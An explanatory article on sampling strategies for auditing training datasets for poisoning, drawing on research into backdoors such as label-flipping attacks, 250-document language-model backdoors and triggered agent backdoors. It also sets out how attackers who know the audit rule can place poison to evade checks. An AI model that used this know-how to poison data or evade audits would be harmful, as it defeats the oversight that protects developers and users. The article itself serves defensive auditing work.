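# Auditing training data for poisoning with a fixed budget of human checks

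## The audit problem: what is checked, by whom and against what

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of a machine-learning model's training data by inserting or modifying samples. One defence is to have people check the data. People are slow and training sets are large, so they can check only part of the data, and they have to decide which part to check and what they can conclude from it.

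A dataset holds N records, where a record is one training example, such as an image with its label, a document, or a prompt with its answer. An attacker has altered or planted k of them, and the auditors can check only n. The auditors know N and n but not k, which may be zero. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) describes a defender who also has no trusted records to compare against, no idea which classes an attacker would care about, and no sign that anyone attacked the dataset. This is probably normal for someone who trains on bought or scraped data.

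The gap between n and N can be very large. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have let an attacker poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned web images. A check of 10,000 randomly chosen records would include one poisoned image on average.

### What an attacker changes

Much of the research concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a chosen trigger is in the input. A model with a backdoor can therefore do well on ordinary tests. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, give two examples for language models. One trigger phrase makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and another makes it produce gibberish. The usual measure is the attack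 success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Poisoning can also work without a trigger. NIST describes attacks that degrade a model's overall performance, which usually show up in its ordinary accuracy figures, and attacks that change its answer on a few chosen inputs, which are notoriously hard to defend against.

For an auditor it matters more which part of the record the attacker touched, because that decides what there is to see. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, sort attacks this way:

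- A **label-only attack** leaves the inputs alone. A photograph of a truck arrives exactly as the camera took it, with the label "deer".
- A **feature-only attack** leaves the labels alone. A photograph of a deer keeps its correct label, but the attacker has added a faint pattern to the pixels.
- A **label-feature attack** changes both. The attacker puts a small patch on the photograph of the truck and relabels it "deer", so that the model learns to connect the patch with deer.

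In their tests, human inspectors caught most of the changed labels and missed most of the changes confined to the image. The categories fit text less neatly. In a prompt-and-answer record, the answer serves as the label, but a document collected for pretraining a language model has no separate label to compare with its content.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only labels, without the trigger ever appearing in the training data. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) demonstrates this with an attack called FLIP on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. FLIP chooses the labels so that training on them moves the model along nearly the same path as training on conventionally poisoned images. With 1,500 labels changed, or 3%, the model classified 99.8% of truck pictures containing the trigger as deer. Its accuracy on ordinary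 pictures fell from 92.4% to 89.9%, a drop that a developer could easily attribute to something else.

### Who can place it

Anyone who supplies part of a record can poison that part. People who write web pages are the largest such group. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, so whoever owns an address at download time decides which image the downloader receives. Carlini and colleagues found enough expired domains for sale that $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. The buyer could change those images but not their captions, which are fixed in the list. Wikipedia's editors revert vandalism within minutes on average, but a bad edit made just before a scheduled snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently. When they wrote, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Maintainers of six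 of the ten datasets adopted the integrity checks the researchers recommended.

Crowd workers supply labels. Jha and colleagues note that workers on an online marketplace labelled ImageNet's more than 14 million images by hand, and that honest workers make enough mistakes for a colluding group to go unnoticed. Contractors who write fine-tuning data supply both the prompt and the answer. An attacker could infiltrate a contracting firm, though Souly and colleagues say the feasibility of this is less well studied than that of poisoning through the web.

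The last supplier is another model. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which may come from a stranger. People had regarded this as safe, and it seems to be for ordinary backdoors. When Jha and colleagues distilled a conventionally backdoored teacher, the student's attack success rate was 0.2%. But a variant of FLIP transferred a backdoor to the student by optimising the teacher's labels for that purpose.

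The supplier matters to an audit because a dataset often records which site, worker or firm each record came from, so poisoned records from one supplier will share that label even when their contents look nothing alike.

### Three goals for one budget

People who commission an audit may want any of three things, and they do not always say which.

An auditor may want to **estimate** the error rate. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case. Each record has a submitted label and a true label that only an expert can supply, and the paper aims to certify some quantity about a particular dataset with as few expert checks as possible. The quantity need not be a plain error rate. The main data are wildlife records from Kenya, used to price biodiversity credits. The submitted labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, and the corrected ones gave 4.94. Mistaking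 cattle for a lion inflates that score far more than confusing two common species.

Auditors may want to **detect** an attack, for which one poisoned record is enough if somebody checks it and recognises it as poisoned. Or they may want to **stop** the attack by finding enough of the poison that a model trained on the remaining data does not have the backdoor.

The FLIP attack shows how much these goals differ. Suppose that the auditors can check 1,419 of the 50,000 records in CIFAR-10, that an inspector spots every wrong label, and that the dataset has no errors besides those the attack introduced. If the auditors draw the records uniformly at random, they find about 43 wrong labels on average, which gives them a good estimate of the error rate, 3% give or take 0.9 percentage points.

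It is also good detection, because the pattern of errors reveals the attack. A label-error rate of 3% is not in itself a sign of one, since Lin and colleagues cite a study that put the average for widely used benchmarks at 3.3%. But of the 1,500 flips that Dey and Islam counted, 1,297 were on pictures of trucks and 1,209 carried the label "deer". About 37 of the 43 errors would therefore be mislabelled trucks, a concentration that annotator fatigue does not produce.

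As a way of stopping the attack, the same sample is close to worthless. Deleting 43 records leaves 1,457 flips in place. Jha and colleagues measured what smaller numbers of flips achieve on the same model:

| Labels flipped | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 150 | 12.4% |
| 300 | 54.9% |
| 500 | 87.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% |
| 1,500 | 99.8% |

To reduce the flips to 150 by uniform sampling, the auditors would have to check about 45,000 records, or nine tenths of the dataset. The remaining flips would probably do less damage than the table shows, because they would be a random 150, while the table uses the 150 that the attack rated most effective.

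The auditors could instead spend the same 1,419 checks on the records ranked most suspicious. Dey and Islam scored each record by how much closer its image was to the average image of another class than to the average of its labeled class. They measured this in a feature space, the numerical representation in which a detection score is computed, using a public image encoder that was not trained on the labels. The 1,419 most suspicious records contained 1,350 of the 1,500 flips and 69 clean images. Removing those flips would leave 150, and the backdoor would very likely be gone or nearly so. But 95% of the checked records were wrong, compared with 3% of the dataset, so reporting the sample's error rate as the dataset's would overstate it by a factor of more than thirty. The auditors would also have learned nothing about the error rate among the 48,581 unchecked records.

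The ranking achieved this result against an attacker who did not account for it, and on an easy pair of classes. When the attack relabelled dogs as cats, the auditors would have needed 3,432 checks to find the same number of flipped labels.

### Where the errors fall

If errors fall **evenly at random**, every record is equally likely to be wrong, so it makes no difference whether the auditors check the first n records in the file or any other n. Few real datasets can be like this, but most quick calculations rely on this assumption.

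Errors can cluster where labelling is hard. In the Kenyan data, corrections bunched strongly by camera station, so the station and the submitted label together were a good guide to where the auditors should look next. In such cases the choice of records matters, and past audits can inform it, because a place that produced errors last month will probably produce them again.

Errors aimed by an attacker differ from natural ones both in where they lie and in how much harm each does. Carlini and colleagues note that large models tolerate a great deal of random label noise, but that a tiny amount of adversarial noise can plant a chosen mistake. In the FLIP experiments, installing a backdoor by mislabelling trucks as deer took about ten times as many records when the trucks were chosen at random as when FLIP selected them. The error rate is therefore a poor guide to danger when someone has chosen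 the errors.

Aimed errors can also look like clustered ones. In the dog-to-cat attack, 1,499 of the 1,500 flips carried the label "cat", and annotators and models confuse cats and dogs even without an attack. A model trained on clean labels still classified 6.1% of the triggered dog pictures as cats, compared with 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer. An auditor who found a few dozen dogs labelled "cat" might reasonably blame the annotators. The auditor also cannot assume that the flips will be concentrated in one class. Dey and Islam stress that FLIP scores the whole training set and that the concentration is a by-product of its optimisation, which other attacks may not share.

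### What the attacker knows

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the machine-learning system, from black-box (little or nothing) to white-box (everything), and calls attacks adaptive if they take the defences into account. In an audit, the relevant knowledge is how the auditors choose what to check.

An attacker who knows **nothing** about the audit places poison wherever it works best. One who knows the **selection rule** can place it where it is less likely to be checked. For example, if a firm rechecks the first fifty labels of every new annotator, a hostile annotator can label fifty honestly and start afterwards. One who knows the **rule and its scores** can work out how suspicious each candidate record would look and use only those that fall below the cutoff. Dey and Islam gave their defence-aware attacker all of this information: the statistic, the encoder and the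 scoring code. However, the attacker could choose only which labels to flip, not what to flip them to, and they present their results as a lower bound on what such an attacker could do.

In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the full audit policy, but they observe that outsiders can often partly learn which samples or annotators a firm tends to recheck. They recommend planning as if the attacker could see the policy, because a plan that survives a leak will probably survive milder conditions. They also want audits to be partly random, so that a leaked policy doesn't reveal which records will be checked. As they acknowledge, this advice assumes a very strong opponent. If the errors in a dataset are honest mistakes, spreading checks out to deter an attacker leaves fewer for the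 places where mistakes are common.

### The parts of an audit

Auditors first choose which records to check, then inspect them. Each record i has an inclusion probability π<sub>i</sub>, the chance that it is chosen. If the record is poisoned, it also has a sensitivity s<sub>i</sub>, the chance that an inspector who looks at it recognises it as poisoned. A poisoned record is found only if it is both chosen and recognised, so the expected number found is the sum of π<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub> over the k poisoned records.

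Then they **act** on what they found: they delete the bad records, correct the labels, reject a whole source, or keep the records that passed as a trusted set for other defences. This step can fail even when the other two go well. In one of Dey and Islam's experiments with a defence-aware attacker, one statistic caught 45.0% of the planted flips and another caught 28.4%. After retraining, the attack success rates were 22.2% and 24.2% respectively, a difference that could not be distinguished from chance over three training runs. Dey and Islam conclude that a defence should be judged by the retrained model and not by its detection score. Researchers can do that because they planted the trigger, but an auditor in the field does not know the trigger and so has to decide how much poison is enough to find without being able to measure the effect of what remains.

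## Uniform random sampling: the chance of meeting a poisoned record

In the LAION-400M example, a sample of 10,000 images contains one poisoned image on average, but the chance that it contains at least one is about 63%, because some samples contain two or three and others contain none. Under uniform sampling, where every record has the same inclusion probability n/N, this chance can be calculated exactly from N, n and k. The calculations here assume that the inspector recognises every poisoned record in the sample. Real inspectors miss some, so the sample sizes are minimums.

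### The formula

Uniform sampling gives every possible set of n records the same chance of being the sample. There are C(N, n) such sets, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N. A sample misses the attack only if all n of its records come from the N − k clean ones, and C(N − k, n) of the sets do. The detection probability is therefore

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n).

If two of ten records are poisoned and the auditors check three at random, 56 of the 120 possible samples contain no poisoned records, so the auditors have a 53% chance of meeting at least one.

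The formula is one case of the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of poisoned records in the sample. Attackers can use the same distribution. *Rapid Poison* (2026) applies it to a pipeline that turns each seed example into three or four training examples, and calculates that 18 poisoned seeds become between 54 and 72 poisoned records.

There is a simpler approximation. Any one poisoned record escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If the k escapes were independent, all of them would happen together with probability (1 − n/N)<sup>k</sup>, which gives

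P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)<sup>k</sup>.

The chances of missing each poisoned record are not quite independent. If the sample misses one, all n checks fall on the remaining N − 1 records, so the next poisoned record is slightly more likely to be checked. The approximation therefore slightly understates the detection probability. It gives 51% instead of 53% for the ten records above, and the difference is negligible in the larger cases here.

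Turning the approximation round gives the sample size for a wanted probability:

n ≈ N × (1 − (1 − P)<sup>1/k</sup>).

If a dataset contains k poisoned records, and k is more than a few dozen, auditors need to check roughly 3/k of the dataset for a 95% chance of finding at least one, or 4.6/k for a 99% chance. If they check n of the dataset's N records and find no poison, they can say with 95% confidence that the dataset holds no more than about 3N/n poisoned records.

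The chance of meeting a poisoned record depends only on N, n and k. An attacker can put all the poison in one class, scatter it over the whole file or hide it among the most ordinary-looking records without changing that chance, because the auditors draw the sample at random. This holds even if the attacker knows the sampling rule, provided that the auditors draw the sample after the attacker's last opportunity to change the data and that nobody can predict the draw. A later section proves that uniform sampling is the minimax plan when any record could be poisoned. The attacker can still lower the chance of detection by using fewer poisoned records or making them harder to recognise.

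### 1,500 wrong labels among 50,000

The FLIP attack on CIFAR-10 changed 1,500 of 50,000 labels. With 100 checks, each changed label has a 0.998 probability of not being checked, and 0.998<sup>1,500</sup> is about 0.05, so the auditors have a 95% chance of checking at least one changed label. On average, they check three. About 150 checks raise the chance to 99%. If the dataset has no other errors, one person can do enough checks in an afternoon to show that something is wrong with it.

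But the calculation depends only on the number of flips, which is an imperfect guide to the harm. When Dey and Islam reran FLIP with a faint wave pattern as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 99.73% of triggered pictures, almost exactly as published. With another published trigger and the same number of flips, it succeeded on only 32.4% in a single run, compared with the published 99.9%. An auditor with 100 checks would have had the same 95% chance of meeting a flip in either dataset.

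### 250 documents in a corpus of any size

Researchers used to describe the strength of an attack mainly by the share of the training data it needed. On that view, size gives a large dataset some protection, because most attackers could not write and place enough text to make up 0.1% of it. Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Each corpus had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

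The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the rise was over 200 by the end of training at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, which made no visible difference. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

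Auditors need to read about 1.2% of a corpus, whatever its size, to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one of 250 poisoned documents. For a corpus measured in tokens, the number of documents they need to read depends on document length. The table assumes a round 1,000 tokens per document, which does not come from the experiments.

| Corpus | Documents (assumed) | Checks for a 95% chance | Chance with 10,000 checks |
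|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion tokens | 6 million | 71,000 | 34% |
| 40 billion tokens | 40 million | 480,000 | 6% |
| 260 billion tokens | 260 million | 3.1 million | 1% |

At one minute per document, checking 3.1 million documents would take about 26 people a year of full-time work. If a team read 10,000 of the 260 million documents and found no poisoned ones, it could rule out only attacks that used more than about 78,000 documents, about 300 times the number Souly and colleagues needed.

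If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, as previously assumed, the sample size n hardly depends on N. For a share of 0.1%, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned record, whether the dataset has a hundred thousand records or a hundred billion. If an attack needs a fixed number of records, as in the new result, n has to grow in proportion to N, so a fixed budget of checks becomes less likely to find a poisoned record as the corpus grows.

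The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a developer adapts a pretrained model with a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German on seeing a trigger. The attack success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 90 poisoned examples, auditors would have to check about 30, 330 and 3,300 examples respectively. In the curves the researchers fitted to their fine-tuning runs, the number of poisoned examples needed grows extremely slowly with dataset size, roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the total. They warn that other formulas could fit the same points.

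An attacker also has to get 250 documents into the corpus, and many will not survive the developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the losses for text posted in the comment sections of web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters of an openly documented pipeline. At these rates, an attacker would succeed on about 0.13% of the pages they tried, so they would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, though they tested it only on simulated sites. A much larger attack of this kind would be much easier for an auditor to detect. If 0.13% of a corpus's documents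 carried planted comments, about 2,300 checks would give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### When 250 is not enough

The gibberish backdoor is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not show that it would survive the further training a model gets before release. In a small test on GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened their language-switching backdoor. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that the number of poisoned documents needed is not always 250.

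In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more ambitious behaviour, in which a trigger makes a command-line agent download and run the attacker's script. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put the models through three stages of clean training. They counted an attack as successful on a task if any of 32 attempts produced the command. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0% at every model size tested. With 2,500, it was at most 0.1% in the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

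In a model of 4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, Hu and colleagues varied the amount of poison while holding the corpus fixed. The final success rate was 20.0% when poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The drop is probably less steep than it looks. The runs at the two lower rates used one random seed each, and the 20.0% came from the best of three seeds, which averaged 10.5%. It also cannot separate share from number, since both fall together when the corpus stays the same size. The runs with 50,000 documents in corpora of different sizes do not settle it either:

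| Parameters | Corpus | Poisoned share of tokens | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither a constant number nor a constant share would predict this, and with one seed per row much of it may be noise.

Fine-tuning provides clearer evidence that the poisoned share of the data can matter. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love a chosen subject, such as Catholicism, and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They removed every answer that mentioned the subject or showed any detectable fondness for it, then trained other models on the rest. Those models still came to name the subject as their favourite. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was just as potent as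 one of 4,000 and 6,000, which has the same 40% poisoned share. Draganov and colleagues present this as a contrast with Souly and colleagues' result.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that became stronger when clean data was added. To make the poisoned records, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests from a user called Michael. A model trained on these lists alone never answered Michael in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, written for other users without the instruction, the trained model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers to Michael peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and was zero when all of them were.

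They propose that this happens because every poisoned record contains both the task and the trigger, so training on poisoned records alone does not tie the German to the name Michael in particular. Clean records of the same task without the name let the model learn the difference. The number of poisoned records still mattered. When they trained a model on old-fashioned bird names to make it talk like someone from the nineteenth century, cutting the poisoned examples from 600 to 100 reduced the effect from about 77% to 7.7%, with the total number of examples held constant.

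This kind of dilution helps the attacker by strengthening the backdoor and making each check less likely to draw a poisoned record. But auditors still need few checks here. If all 5,000 records are poisoned, a single check will draw one. After dilution to 105,000 records, about 60 checks give a 95% chance of drawing one, and for Draganov and colleagues' 40% mixture, six checks give the same chance. When an attack needs a large share of poisoned records, drawing one is easy, and the hard part is seeing something wrong with a list of numbers or a harmless three-word answer.

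Graf and colleagues planted claims in training data that one company's products were better than a rival's and measured how far the model's preference moved. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, it moved by 11.2 percentage points when 0.001% of tokens were poisoned, 18.7 at 0.01% and 19.0 at 0.1%. The number of poisoned tokens rose with their share in these runs, but the larger models had proportionally larger corpora, so comparing models of different sizes helps separate the two. A 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and a 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were each trained on about 270,000 poisoned tokens, and their preferences moved by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison in each, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. This suggests that the effect depends more on the number of poisoned tokens than on their share, although the models also differ in size, and a larger model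 may learn more from each example. After instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, the shift in the 1.3-billion-parameter model was only 2 to 3 points.

Auditors should therefore set k to the number of poisoned documents that the behaviour they fear would require. In a corpus of 100 million documents, a 95% chance of meeting the poison takes about 1.2 million checks if the attack needs 250 documents, 120,000 if it needs 2,500, and 6,000 if it needs 50,000. A uniform sample is thus a reasonable defence only against attacks that need a lot of poison. Since nobody has established the minimum for most behaviours, auditors should probably report which values of k their sample could have detected, so that readers can judge whether smaller attacks are plausible.

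### Finding one and removing enough

Under uniform sampling, removing the poison takes far more checks than detecting it, as in the FLIP example, because a sample of n records contains nk/N poisoned ones on average. The auditors therefore remove, on average, the same fraction of the poison as they read of the dataset.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked and 100 did not, so auditors in the language-model case could aim to leave no more than 100. To get from 250 to 100, they would have to remove 60% of the poison, and so read 60% of the corpus. That is 156 million documents out of 260 million, compared with 3.1 million for detection. Reading 60% would leave 100 only on average, and to be 95% sure of leaving no more than that, they would have to read about 65%. These figures may be too pessimistic, since the researchers tried nothing between 100 and 250, and the attack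 might already fail at 200. Reaching 200 would still mean reading a fifth of the corpus.

Ten times as much poison cuts the checks needed for detection to a tenth, but removing half of it still means reading half of the data. A uniform sample is therefore best used to detect poisoning. If it turns up a poisoned record, the auditors can use what they learn from that record to search the rest of the dataset with fewer checks than random reading would take.

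### Errors that nobody intended

The alarm works only if auditors can tell a poisoned record from an ordinary mistake. A document that turns into gibberish after a strange phrase is at least suspicious, but a truck labeled "deer" might be an annotator's mistake. If 3% of the labels in a dataset are wrong by accident, 100 checks will find three errors on average without any attacker. The 95% detection probability worked out above is then meaningless, because a clean dataset would set off the alarm just as often.

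One remedy is to ask whether there are more errors than there should be. Suppose that the auditors know the natural error rate, p<sub>0</sub>, and want to notice if an attack has raised it to p<sub>1</sub>. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no attack, and want an 80% chance of raising the alarm when there is one. The standard calculation for a one-sided test gives

n ≈ [ (1.645 √(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.842 √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>))) / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) ]².

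The difference between the two rates is in the denominator and the whole expression is squared, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample. For 50,000 records with a natural error rate of 3%, this gives:

| Labels flipped by the attacker | Total error rate | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 6% | 260 |
| 500 | 4% | 2,000 |
| 250 | 3.5% | 7,600 |

Since 500 well-chosen flips were enough for an 87.2% attack success rate in Jha and colleagues' experiments, an attacker can get a fairly reliable backdoor while adding a single percentage point to the error rate. (The calculation treats the dataset as very large. For 50,000 records, the 7,600 falls to about 6,600, because the sample is then a sizeable part of the whole.)

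The table also makes the method look better than it is, because auditors rarely know the natural error rate to within half a percentage point. If they have to measure it on an older, trusted dataset, distinguishing an error rate of 3.5% from one of 3% takes roughly 15,500 checks in each dataset. If the datasets differ in difficulty or in who labelled them, no number of checks will help, because a real difference in the error rate would not be evidence of an attack.

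Counting each kind of error separately is more informative than counting the total. Ten classes allow 90 different confusions, such as a truck labeled "deer" or a frog labeled "ship". Suppose that natural errors are spread evenly over all 90 and that an attacker has flipped 250 trucks to "deer". A sample of 1,000 records then contains about 30 natural errors, or one for every three kinds of confusion, and about five of the flipped trucks. If the auditors raise the alarm whenever any one confusion appears four or more times, the risk of a false alarm is under 4% and the chance of catching the attack is 78%. This test performs nearly as well as the error-rate test with about an eighth of the checks, and the auditors do not have to guess beforehand which classes the attacker targeted.

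The assumption that natural errors spread evenly favors the auditors. If dogs labeled "cat" were ten times as common as the average confusion, the auditors would need more than three times as many checks to have the same chance of noticing 250 more added by an attacker. An attacker could also spread the flips over several kinds of confusion, if the backdoor still worked, so that the auditors could rely only on the total number of errors.

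## Stratified and weighted sampling when errors are not aimed

Uniform sampling checks classes that annotators rarely mislabel as heavily as cats and dogs, which they often confuse. Auditors who know roughly where honest mistakes are concentrated can use that knowledge to measure a dataset's error rate more precisely with the same number of checks. The methods come from survey statistics and financial auditing, and they work well if nobody has placed the errors on purpose.

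### Proportional stratification

Suppose the auditors divide the dataset's N records into strata, for example one per class or one per supplier. Stratum h holds N<sub>h</sub> records, and the auditors draw a uniform sample of n<sub>h</sub> of them. If a share p<sub>h</sub> of that sample is wrong, they estimate the dataset's error rate as the sum of (N<sub>h</sub>/N) × p<sub>h</sub> over all strata.

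Under proportional stratification, each stratum gets checks in proportion to its size, so n<sub>h</sub> = n × N<sub>h</sub>/N. Every record keeps the inclusion probability n/N that it has under uniform sampling. The difference is that the sample can no longer contain too many records from an error-prone class by bad luck. Only the variation inside the strata remains, and the variance of the estimate is

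Σ (N<sub>h</sub>/N)² × σ<sub>h</sub>² / n<sub>h</sub>,

where σ<sub>h</sub> is the standard deviation within stratum h. If a record is either right or wrong and a share e<sub>h</sub> of the stratum is wrong, then σ<sub>h</sub> = √(e<sub>h</sub>(1 − e<sub>h</sub>)). (The formula leaves out a correction that matters only when the sample is a large part of a stratum.)

Auditors can also build strata from an automatic score. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, estimated the average human rating of language-model answers from a limited number of ratings. They sorted the answers into ten groups by a score from another model, then sampled from each group in proportion to its size. In eight comparisons on human-preference data, sampling without the groups raised the mean squared error by between 7% and 62%. The benefit almost disappeared when they shuffled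 the scores among the answers, so it came from the information in the scores, not the grouping itself.

### Neyman allocation

Proportional stratification still sends most of the checks to the largest stratum, even if nearly every label there is right. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the split that makes the variance as small as possible:

n<sub>h</sub> = n × N<sub>h</sub>σ<sub>h</sub> / Σ N<sub>j</sub>σ<sub>j</sub>.

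The variance of the estimate is lowest when each stratum gets checks in proportion to its size N<sub>h</sub> times its standard deviation σ<sub>h</sub>. One more check in a stratum that already has n<sub>h</sub> checks lowers the variance by an amount proportional to (N<sub>h</sub>σ<sub>h</sub>/n<sub>h</sub>)². If that amount differed between two strata, moving a check to the stratum where it is larger would improve the estimate, so the best allocation makes it equal across strata.

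An audit of 50,000 records might divide them into an easy stratum of 40,000, where the auditors predict that 1% of the labels are wrong, and a hard stratum of 10,000, where they predict 20%. The standard deviations are then about 0.0995 and 0.4. Neyman allocation divides checks in proportion to each stratum's size times its standard deviation, which is 3,980 for the easy stratum and 4,000 for the hard one. Of 1,000 checks, 499 therefore go to the easy stratum and 501 to the hard one, whereas proportional stratification would split them 800 to 200. If the predictions are right, uniform sampling would need about 1,800 checks to be as precise as Neyman allocation is with 1,000.

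Checking records in proportion to the suspected error rate itself would lose the entire gain over uniform sampling. It would put 167 checks in the easy stratum and 833 in the hard one. Substituting n<sub>h</sub> ∝ N<sub>h</sub>e<sub>h</sub> into the variance formula gives e(1 − e)/n, where e is the overall error rate, which equals the variance under uniform sampling. This allocation puts too many checks in the hard stratum, because that stratum's error rate is twenty times that of the easy one but its standard deviation is only four times as large.

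The rule extends to checks that differ in cost or importance. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) make the number of human answers for each survey question proportional to √(importance × remaining variance / cost per answer). So a medical image that costs four times as much to check as an ordinary photograph should get half as many checks, other things being equal. Ye and Yoganarasimhan predicted the variances from earlier surveys. Together with a correction to the estimates, this allocation cut the mean squared error by 11.4% in one dataset and 10.5% in another, compared with collecting the same number of answers to every question. Perfect knowledge of the variances would have cut it by 14.5% and 17.1%.

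Poor predictions can make Neyman allocation worse than proportional stratification. Liu and colleagues compared the two on 19 question-answering systems, where humans judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer. They used the automatic score to predict each stratum's variance. Neyman allocation lowered the mean squared error for 13 systems and raised it for six, with changes from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the scores in the top stratum implied near certainty that the evidence supported the answers, so Neyman allocation cut that stratum from 25 checks to five. Humans accepted only 77% of those answers, so the stratum was among those that most needed checks. Making the predicted probabilities more extreme raised the error in 26 of 27 configurations, and making them less extreme lowered it in 20. Auditors who are unsure of their predictions should therefore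 make them less extreme.

### Inverse-probability weighting

A sample that favours error-prone records overstates the error rate if the auditors simply count its errors. In the two-stratum example, a sample drawn by Neyman allocation would contain about 5 errors from the easy stratum and 100 from the hard one. Those 105 errors make up 10.5% of the sample, although only 4.8% of the dataset is wrong.

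The remedy is to divide each finding by the record's inclusion probability. The auditors check one in 80 of the easy records and one in 20 of the hard ones, so each error in the easy stratum stands for about 80 errors in the dataset and each error in the hard stratum for about 20. The 105 errors then represent 5 × 80 + 100 × 20 = 2,400 errors, or 4.8% of 50,000. In general, the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ y<sub>i</sub>/π<sub>i</sub>,

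where the sum runs over the checked records, and y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if record i is wrong and 0 if it is right. Record i enters the sample with probability π<sub>i</sub> and then adds y<sub>i</sub>/π<sub>i</sub>, so its average contribution is y<sub>i</sub>. The estimate is therefore right on average wherever the errors lie.

Reweighting a sample to estimate the error rate works only if every record has some chance of selection. If an audit checks only the most suspicious records, all the others have an inclusion probability of zero, and no reweighting can recover the error rate of the full dataset.

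Very small selection probabilities are also a problem. If a record with a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection is drawn and turns out to be wrong, it counts as 10,000 errors. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) warns that a model may report almost no uncertainty about a record it has badly wrong, which makes the variance of the estimate very large. The paper therefore mixes the score-based rule with a uniform one, so that no probability comes close to zero. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) adjusts the mixture to the quality of the scores, so that the estimate is never worse than under uniform sampling.

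That guarantee is fairly weak. When Liu and colleagues adapted the method to their 19 question-answering systems, it beat its uniform counterpart on 18 but beat proportional stratification on only four. They recommend proportional stratification by score as a starting point, which seems sensible for a first audit, when nobody yet knows how good the scores are.

### Sampling by value and stopping early

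Financial auditors often care more about the amount of money misstated than about the number of wrong entries. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes how financial auditors commonly sample accounts in proportion to an upper bound on the error, using each account's reported dollar value as the bound. An invoice for $100,000 can be overstated by much more than one for $100, so it gets a proportionally larger chance of selection. Similarly, auditors who want to estimate the share of a corpus's tokens in faulty documents could sample documents in proportion to their length.

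*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a procedure with a guarantee. Let w<sub>i</sub> be a transaction's share of the total reported value and f<sub>i</sub> the fraction by which it is misstated, between 0 and 1. The auditors want to estimate the misstated share of the total reported value, Σ w<sub>i</sub>f<sub>i</sub>. A risk-limiting financial audit must produce an interval no wider than ε that contains this number with probability at least 1 − δ. If the auditors need complete certainty, the best plan is to check transactions from the largest down until the unchecked ones make up less than ε of the value. If they accept a small risk of error and draw at random, they can stop much earlier.

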